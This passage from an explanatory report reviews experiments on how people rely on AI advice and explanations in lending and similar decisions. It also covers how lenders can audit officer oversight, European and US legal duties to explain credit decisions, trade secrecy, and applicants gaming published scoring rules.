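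The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations led to a smaller increase, but slowed people's decisions. About 30 percent of the people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31 percent of those who saw neutral explanations and 23 and 24 percent in the two persuasive groups. That drop could be due to chance, but persuasion clearly didn't produce the improvement a designer might hope for.

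Another idea is to split the advice into parts. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each car, based on the photographs, the written specifications, and both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three, and half of each group also received explanations.

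| | Combined verdict only | All three verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| **Correct decisions** | **61.8%** | **66.9%** |

The fuller display raised participants' accuracy, the usual measure of success. It did so because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was right in 75 percent of cases. They did not become better at telling right advice from wrong, and they would have been even more accurate if they had followed the AI every time.

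With the fuller display, people would reject good advice 72 fewer times in 1,000 cases but accept 20 more of the AI's mistakes. The display therefore does more harm than good if accepting a mistake is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice.

Showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications made them less likely to override wrong advice mainly when the verdicts matched. In those cases, the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5 to 25 percent. When the verdicts conflicted, the share barely changed. A match was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

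### Why explanations rarely expose errors

An explanation usually describes how the model reached its answer, but the officer needs evidence about the applicant to find out whether that answer is right. She can read "short credit history and a missed payment" in a few seconds, but she has to open the bank records to check whether the payment was missed. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people weigh this effort against the benefit, and follow wrong advice less often when a correct answer is worth much more to them.

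Explanations also persuade people, whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with links to sources, and some with both.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
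|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Minutes per right answer | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per wrong answer | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question that might have revealed a mistake.

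An explanation may also make people feel less responsible. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, tested explanations on 200 people classifying prices. Their direct effect was to make people less likely to be misled by the AI. But they also led people to trust its competence more and assign it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with being misled more often. The researchers randomized only the explanations, so the evidence that trust and responsibility caused the errors is weaker.

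### What has helped

Having people decide before they see the advice is one of the better-supported remedies. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each price before seeing the model. Those who then saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments, perhaps because they noticed the unusual number of bathrooms before the weights distracted them. Other differences between the experiments could also have contributed. Raees and Papangelis also list "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they can accept advice, among the methods that worked.

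The drawback is that the model saves the officer no time, because she has to do the whole job herself first. If she needs six minutes to judge an application unaided and one more to compare her answer with the score, each case takes seven minutes. A lender could require this only for large loans and a random sample of the rest. It should not limit the requirement to cases near the cut-off, because a wrong fact can also produce a score far from the cut-off.

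Making the advice easier to check has also helped. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by 6. With sources, people spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on right ones. Adding an explanation as well undid most of the benefit on wrong answers.

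However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people answered 37 percent of questions correctly if they opened a source, compared with 24 percent if they had sources but ignored them. They also took longer to answer when they opened a source, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of the difference may be that those who did were more careful.

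The lender's system could show each point on the card beside the bank entry that produced it, so the officer could check a fact without opening another file. It could also flag applicants unlike anyone in the training data, as the note in the apartment experiment did for unusual homes. Such a note takes seconds to read, but someone must first decide what counts as unusual.

The evidence on whether showing a model's uncertainty helps is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw the model's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Raees and Papangelis list another study that found no effect. An uncertainty percentage takes little time to read, but it can help only if it is higher when the model is more likely to be wrong. The lender's card already prints a risk for each total, so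 an officer can see that a refusal at 3 points (27 percent) is a closer call than one at 5 (73 percent). The lender should check that about 27 in 100 borrowers with 3 points default.

Training can teach people when to rely on themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents either predicted the listing prices of apartments or handed the task to an AI, without seeing its prediction first. Some of them first studied graphs of how each feature affected the AI's predictions. On average, these agents expected to be right 44 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the others. Both groups were badly overconfident. Those who studied the graphs came within 10 percent of the true price only 14 percent of the time, and the others did so 11 percent of the time.

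The agents who had seen the graphs delegated 54 percent of the cases to the AI instead of 41 percent, and the average error across all cases fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The training takes little time, since the whole study lasted around 12 minutes, and people need it only once. But the agents learned about their own limits, not how to spot the AI's errors. If the model had been less accurate than the agents, the same loss of confidence could have done harm. The graphs came from SHAP, but an additive model could supply exact curves for this kind of training.

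*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and recommends judging that support by people's performance and recovery from errors as well as by their confidence and trust. Most of the published experiments are a poor guide to how trained staff would respond, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used members of the public or online workers. A lender should therefore try these remedies on its own officers before choosing one.

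### When the power to override is empty

A loan officer may be allowed to override a model but be unable to do so in practice. The simplest reason is workload. An officer with 160 applications to decide in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check at most 48 and has no time for the other 112. The lender would get more from her if it assigned her 48 cases to check properly and admitted that the model decides the rest.

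Blame can have the same effect. Suppose that an officer who follows bad advice gets into a little trouble, while one who overrides good advice gets into five times as much. If p is the chance that the advice is wrong, she is better off overriding only when

(1 − p) × 5 < p × 1

which requires p to be above 5/6, or 83 percent. She will then approve or refuse people against her own judgment whenever she is only 70 percent sure that the model is wrong. No explanation of the model will change this, but the lender can, by asking officers to justify a random sample of the decisions in which they followed the advice as well as those in which they didn't.

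An officer also needs information the model lacks. If she sees only the five facts on the card, she has little to add, and overriding the model may do more harm than good. In the used-car experiment, people rejected the AI's advice in 30.5 percent of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. An officer who reads in a letter that the applicant missed a payment while in hospital has a much better reason to override the score. The manager who turned away Carmen Arroyo's son had no such information.

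The override must also take effect, as the correction to Rodríguez's questionnaire never did.

### Checking oversight in a running system

The lender can't tell from the override rate alone whether officers are checking the model's advice. If they override 1 percent of it, the model may be excellent or the officers may have stopped looking. To find out, the lender can take past applications for which it knows the right answer, attach wrong advice to some and right advice to others, and mix them in with the day's work. The cases with right advice are needed so that an officer can't pass by rejecting everything. The lender must stop the test decisions before they affect anyone. Officers should know that such tests happen, but not which cases they are.

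If officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 26 to 54 percent. At that rate, if the model is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 applicants, officers will miss about 60 of those errors. The lender should compare the catch rate on busy and quiet days, and at the start and end of a shift. If the rate falls as the workload rises, officers need smaller caseloads more than better explanations.

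The system can also hide the score in a random sample of real cases until the officer has recorded her own decision. The lender can then see how often she changes her mind and in which direction. To learn whether the changes were improvements, the lender can check repayment records for approved loans. Refused loans have no such records, so a second officer who hasn't seen the score should judge a sample of them.

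The records should show how long each decision took, which documents the officer opened, and what happened after each override. An auditor can check whether the last 20 overrides changed the decisions applicants received, and ask officers privately what happens to people who override often. If officers still miss most of the planted errors after the lender has reduced their workload and given them better information, the lender should treat the model as the decision-maker. The model then has to be accurate enough, and open enough to challenge, to make these decisions unsupervised.

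## Deciding what to disclose: legal duties, trade secrets and gaming

The law partly determines how open a lender's model must be. European law gives applicants several overlapping rights to an explanation, and American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Lenders and their suppliers often want to disclose less, because rivals could copy a published model and applicants could learn to game it.

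### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made solely by a computer that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because only the law's preamble mentions such a right.

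They also disagreed about who owed the information when two companies shared the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay their debts, and banks use the scores to decide whether to lend. When a refused applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score, the agency withheld the features and weights as a trade secret. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on the lawsuit, explains that SCHUFA only produced the score, while the bank that refused the loan couldn't explain it.

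The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The ruling therefore covers many systems in which a loan officer formally decides but nearly always follows the model. It did not settle how much the scoring agency has to explain, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

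### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested her credit was very good. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting".

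An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The agency still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again. The court in the new case appointed an expert, who thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check that this information was true, she would also need a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

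The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from providing one. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is adequate, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

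The word "actually" matters for opaque models because an unfaithful post-hoc explanation doesn't describe the procedure the company applied. The ruling doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful, so an unfaithful one could be accepted until somebody checked it. The court's objection to formulas applies to complicated ones, whereas the small lender's card, with an applicant's points marked on it, is short enough to serve as the explanation.

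A counterfactual could also satisfy the court while leaving an error in an applicant's file undiscovered. The judges dealt with this separately, under another part of Article 15, which lets people see the data a company holds about them and check that it is correct. A refused applicant therefore has reason to ask for both the explanation and the file.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that no country may decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. It stops companies from judging their own claims, but it is slow. More than five years after the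 Austrian judgment, the CJEU sent the case back to the Vienna court to decide what the customer should receive.

### Newer duties in Europe

A new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Under Article 18(8), an applicant can demand human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. It must also listen to the applicant's point of view and review the decision if asked. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this one applies even when a person is involved in the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer approve each result.

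The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by regulating the system as well as the individual decision. It places the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its accuracy and limits.
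- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it.
- **Article 86** gives a person seriously harmed by a decision based on the system's output the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

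In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, while the Act's general starting date stayed the same. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on the wording it was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

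It may have little effect before December 2027, however. The amended Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III rules start, unless the design changes significantly from then on. This exemption covers the credit-scoring systems now in use. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, it ends in August 2030. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are also postponed. Courts could read these provisions differently, but an applicant refused a loan today has a stronger case under the GDPR or the credit directive.

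### American notices of refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give refused applicants specific reasons, or tell them they can request those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons for a refusal (an "adverse action"). Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons.

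It also describes ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who barely qualified. On the small lender's card, people with 2 points barely qualify. Suppose they average 0.6 points for missed payments and 1.0 for credit use. The refused applicant has 3 points for a missed payment and 2 for credit use, so she is 2.4 points worse on missed payments and 1.0 worse on credit use. The lender lists the missed payment first, then her credit use.

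Anyone with the card and the averages can repeat this calculation. A lender with a black box has no points to compare, so it needs a post-hoc attribution, and the order of the reasons may depend on the method and comparison group it chose. In guidance issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a model's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. The Bureau can withdraw that guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it is part of the Act.

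The law allows many of these notices to be vague. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. Together, the two notices do more to expose a false record than a counterfactual would.

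### What these laws require of a model

| Law | Which decisions | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Made by a computer alone, or relying heavily on its score | Their data, and the procedure and principles applied to them |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation and a review by a person |
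| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without a computer | The principal reasons |

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, but a developer could try to meet it with instructions and an explanation tool, and Article 14 refers to such tools. A post-hoc explanation can satisfy every law in the table as long as it is true and clear. The laws still favour interpretable models indirectly, because a lender with a scorecard can prove that its reasons are true by adding up the points, while a lender with a black box has to rely on tests that post-hoc methods often fail.

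Current explanations may not be clear enough. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a refused loan. The decision came from a random forest that was right in 81.5 percent of test cases. Nine experts answered a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers interviewed six.

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and inadequate for exercising legal rights. A SHAP chart of the model as a whole did worst, because it contained nothing about the applicant. Counterfactuals from a program called DiCE did somewhat better. A small majority of the experts who saw them thought an applicant could use them to contest the refusal, but not to check that it was lawful and fair. One said they seemed "great to make a customer happy" but did not help with assessing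 discrimination. The experts' views were almost the same whether or not the refusal had been correct.

Six people saw DiCE's explanations and four saw those from a program that produces rules, so the results for each method are only suggestive. The experts saw charts and tables much like those that data scientists use, and several asked for plain text instead. A better presentation might have changed their opinion. The study also didn't include an interpretable model, so it can't show that a scorecard would have satisfied them.

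### A duty to use interpretable models

In her 2019 paper, Rudin considered a stronger law that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model with the same performance exists. London's argument that simpler models can lead to deaths has limited force against this proposal, because the ban would not require anyone to accept worse performance.

The proposal is hard to enforce because nobody can prove that no interpretable model exists. The seller of a black box also has a reason to search badly for one, for example by testing only a greedy decision tree from the 1980s. A regulator would have to specify which methods the company must try. It could require an optimal tree, a point score and an additive model, test them on the same held-out cases as the black box, and set the largest acceptable loss in performance beforehand.

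The law would also have to define "interpretable", and Rudin says the definition depends on the field. A limit on the number of rules would be easy to check, but companies could meet it with rules too long for anyone to follow. Without a limit, a seller could present a list of 74 rules as interpretable. A more reliable test would be to give the model to people like its intended users and see whether they can work out a prediction and find a planted error.

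A black box could be two points better than an interpretable model this year and no better after the economy changes, so the company would have to repeat the comparison. For some tasks, such as reading an applicant's letters, there may be no interpretable model to compare it with.

Rudin also proposes a weaker version of the ban, in which organizations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be much easier to enforce. A court considering COMPAS, for instance, would have known that a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as well in one county. Companies could still report an interpretable model that performs poorly, but if they gave an independent team access to the data, that team could look for a better one. The reporting requirement is a sensible first step for most high-stakes decisions. The full ban is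 easiest to justify for pretrial detention, where the data are simple tables and researchers have already found short, accurate models.

### Trade secrets and the market for opaque models

A customer who buys a short scorecard could use it for years without paying again, whereas a company that keeps its formula secret can charge for every score. Rudin argues that this gives companies a reason to sell black boxes even if a simple model would work as well, and that the people who profit from a model often suffer none of the consequences of its mistakes.

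Secrecy protects a company's investment in a model. Collecting and cleaning records and testing the model can cost far more than writing down the result, and a company that can't recover the expense may not do the work. But a buyer can pay for the work directly. A state could hire a firm to build a scorecard, test it on local cases and update it every year, and then publish the card. A philanthropic foundation paid to develop the Public Safety Assessment, so this work can also be funded without sales.

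Houston's school district rated teachers with scores they could not check, because the company that calculated them kept its method secret. In 2017, a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of an unfair procedure could go to trial. He reasoned that if a public agency bases dismissals on a secret method that people can't check, the right remedy is to end that policy and let the company keep its secret. The district later agreed to stop using unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers.

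Idaho went further in 2019 with a law that opens the data and records used to build and test pretrial risk tools to public inspection. Defendants can see the calculations behind their own scores, and nobody can use a trade secret to block a defendant's request for evidence about the tool. The law doesn't require the model to be simple, so a defendant could still receive a formula he cannot understand.

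### When publishing a rule changes behaviour

People who know a rule may change what they do. The change is an improvement if it makes the outcome better and manipulation if it changes only the feature. On the lender's card, paying off debt to lower one's credit use is an improvement, while getting a higher credit limit to lower it is manipulation.

Suppose 500 applicants have 1 point, and 5 percent of them default, as the card predicts. Another 100 have 3 points because of high credit use, and 27 percent of these would default. After the lender publishes the card, all 100 get their totals down to 1:

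| Applicants who now have 1 point | Number | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Had 1 point already | 500 | 25 |
| Paid off debt, lowering their risk to 5% | 40 | 2 |
| Only raised their credit limit | 60 | 16 |
| **Total** | **600** | **43** |

The default rate at 1 point rises from 5 to 7.2 percent. The lender may charge more or lower its cut-off, and the 540 applicants who did not manipulate anything would share the cost. If all 100 had paid off debt instead, the rate would have stayed at 5 percent, the lender would have gained 100 good customers, and publishing the card would have helped everyone.

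Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied the problem in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). In a simple version of their model, each unit of a feature raises a person's score by w, and changing the feature by an amount Δ costs her ½cΔ². If she values each point of the score at 1, she gains wΔ − ½cΔ², which is largest when

Δ = w / c

If w is 2, someone with a cost c of 1 changes the feature by 2 and gains 4 points, while someone with a cost of 4 changes it by 0.5 and gains 1. If they behaved identically before, their scores are now 3 points apart. Manipulation damages the ranking because some people find it easier than others. If everyone had the same cost, all their scores would rise equally and the lender could subtract the increase.

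Their remedy is to choose weights that will predict well after people have reacted to them, which usually means relying less on features that are easy to change. They tested the idea in Kenya, where some lenders use records of phone use to decide who gets a small loan. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, such as how much they called or texted, to learn how hard each habit was to change. They then paid people according to how a rule classified them, and told some of them what the rule was.

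People changed their phone use to suit the rule. When they knew the rules, those designed to withstand manipulation predicted better than those from standard methods. This is evidence that disclosure can make predictions less accurate, and that better design can reduce the loss. But participants were competing for small payments rather than loans. Sending more texts is also much easier than paying off a debt, so the loss is probably smaller for features like those on the lender's card.

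Officials can game rules too. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the poverty scores that determined who could receive welfare in Colombia. After local officials learned the formula, an unusually large number of households had scores just on the eligible side of the cut-off. The pattern was stronger where elections for mayor were more competitive, and weaker in places with more newspaper readers or community groups. The officials who knew the formula could also alter the records, and outside scrutiny seems to have limited the abuse.

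Gaming is therefore a good reason to choose features carefully, and sometimes a reason to keep a rule secret, but it doesn't justify secrecy in general. A defendant can't change his age at first arrest by learning how many points it carries. Rudin argues that a rule people can easily game was probably badly designed. That is often true, although a feature may be both predictive and easy to fake. The lender could replace credit use with total debt as a share of income, check it against bank records, and require that it stay low for six months. Keeping the card secret instead would stop some manipulation, but it would also deprive the 40 applicants who paid off their debts of the information that led them to do so.

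### Who should see what

A lender can give different people different information, depending on what they need to check, instead of publishing everything or keeping everything secret.

| Who | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The features, the reasons for them and the error rates for each group | Whether the model should count these facts, and whether it does better than the alternative |
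| Affected person | Their complete file, the reasons for the decision and a way to appeal | Whether the facts are right and whether any are missing |
| Auditor | The model, its test data, a record of edits and the means to run new cases | Whether the error rates are true, whether features act as proxies, and whether explanations are faithful |
| Court | Anything relevant to the dispute, in confidence if necessary | Whether the stated reasons match the decision, and whether secrecy is justified |

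An auditor can find that a model treats one group worse than another, but can't know that a particular applicant never missed a payment. The applicant knows her own payment history, but her file doesn't show whether the lender approves similar people. A court can demand both kinds of evidence, but only after someone brings a case, and few people will do that over a small loan.

Auditors also need legal powers, because a company can refuse a voluntary request. An auditor with the power to order a new score could have got Rodríguez his corrected number while the weights stayed secret. The 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies to explain the systems it supervises and provide access to them. They also let bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents through the authorities that supervise AI products. These powers are most useful for opaque models. If the lender publishes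 its card, anyone can calculate how the lender would treat an imaginary applicant, and auditors can spend their time checking whether the facts and the estimated risks are right.

Some checks should remain secret from applicants. A lender may compare bank statements with known forgeries, and publishing the details would mostly help forgers. The AI Act's list of high-risk credit systems excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An applicant wrongly suspected of forgery still needs protection, so staff should contact her bank before the lender refuses her. An auditor should also see how often such suspicions prove false.
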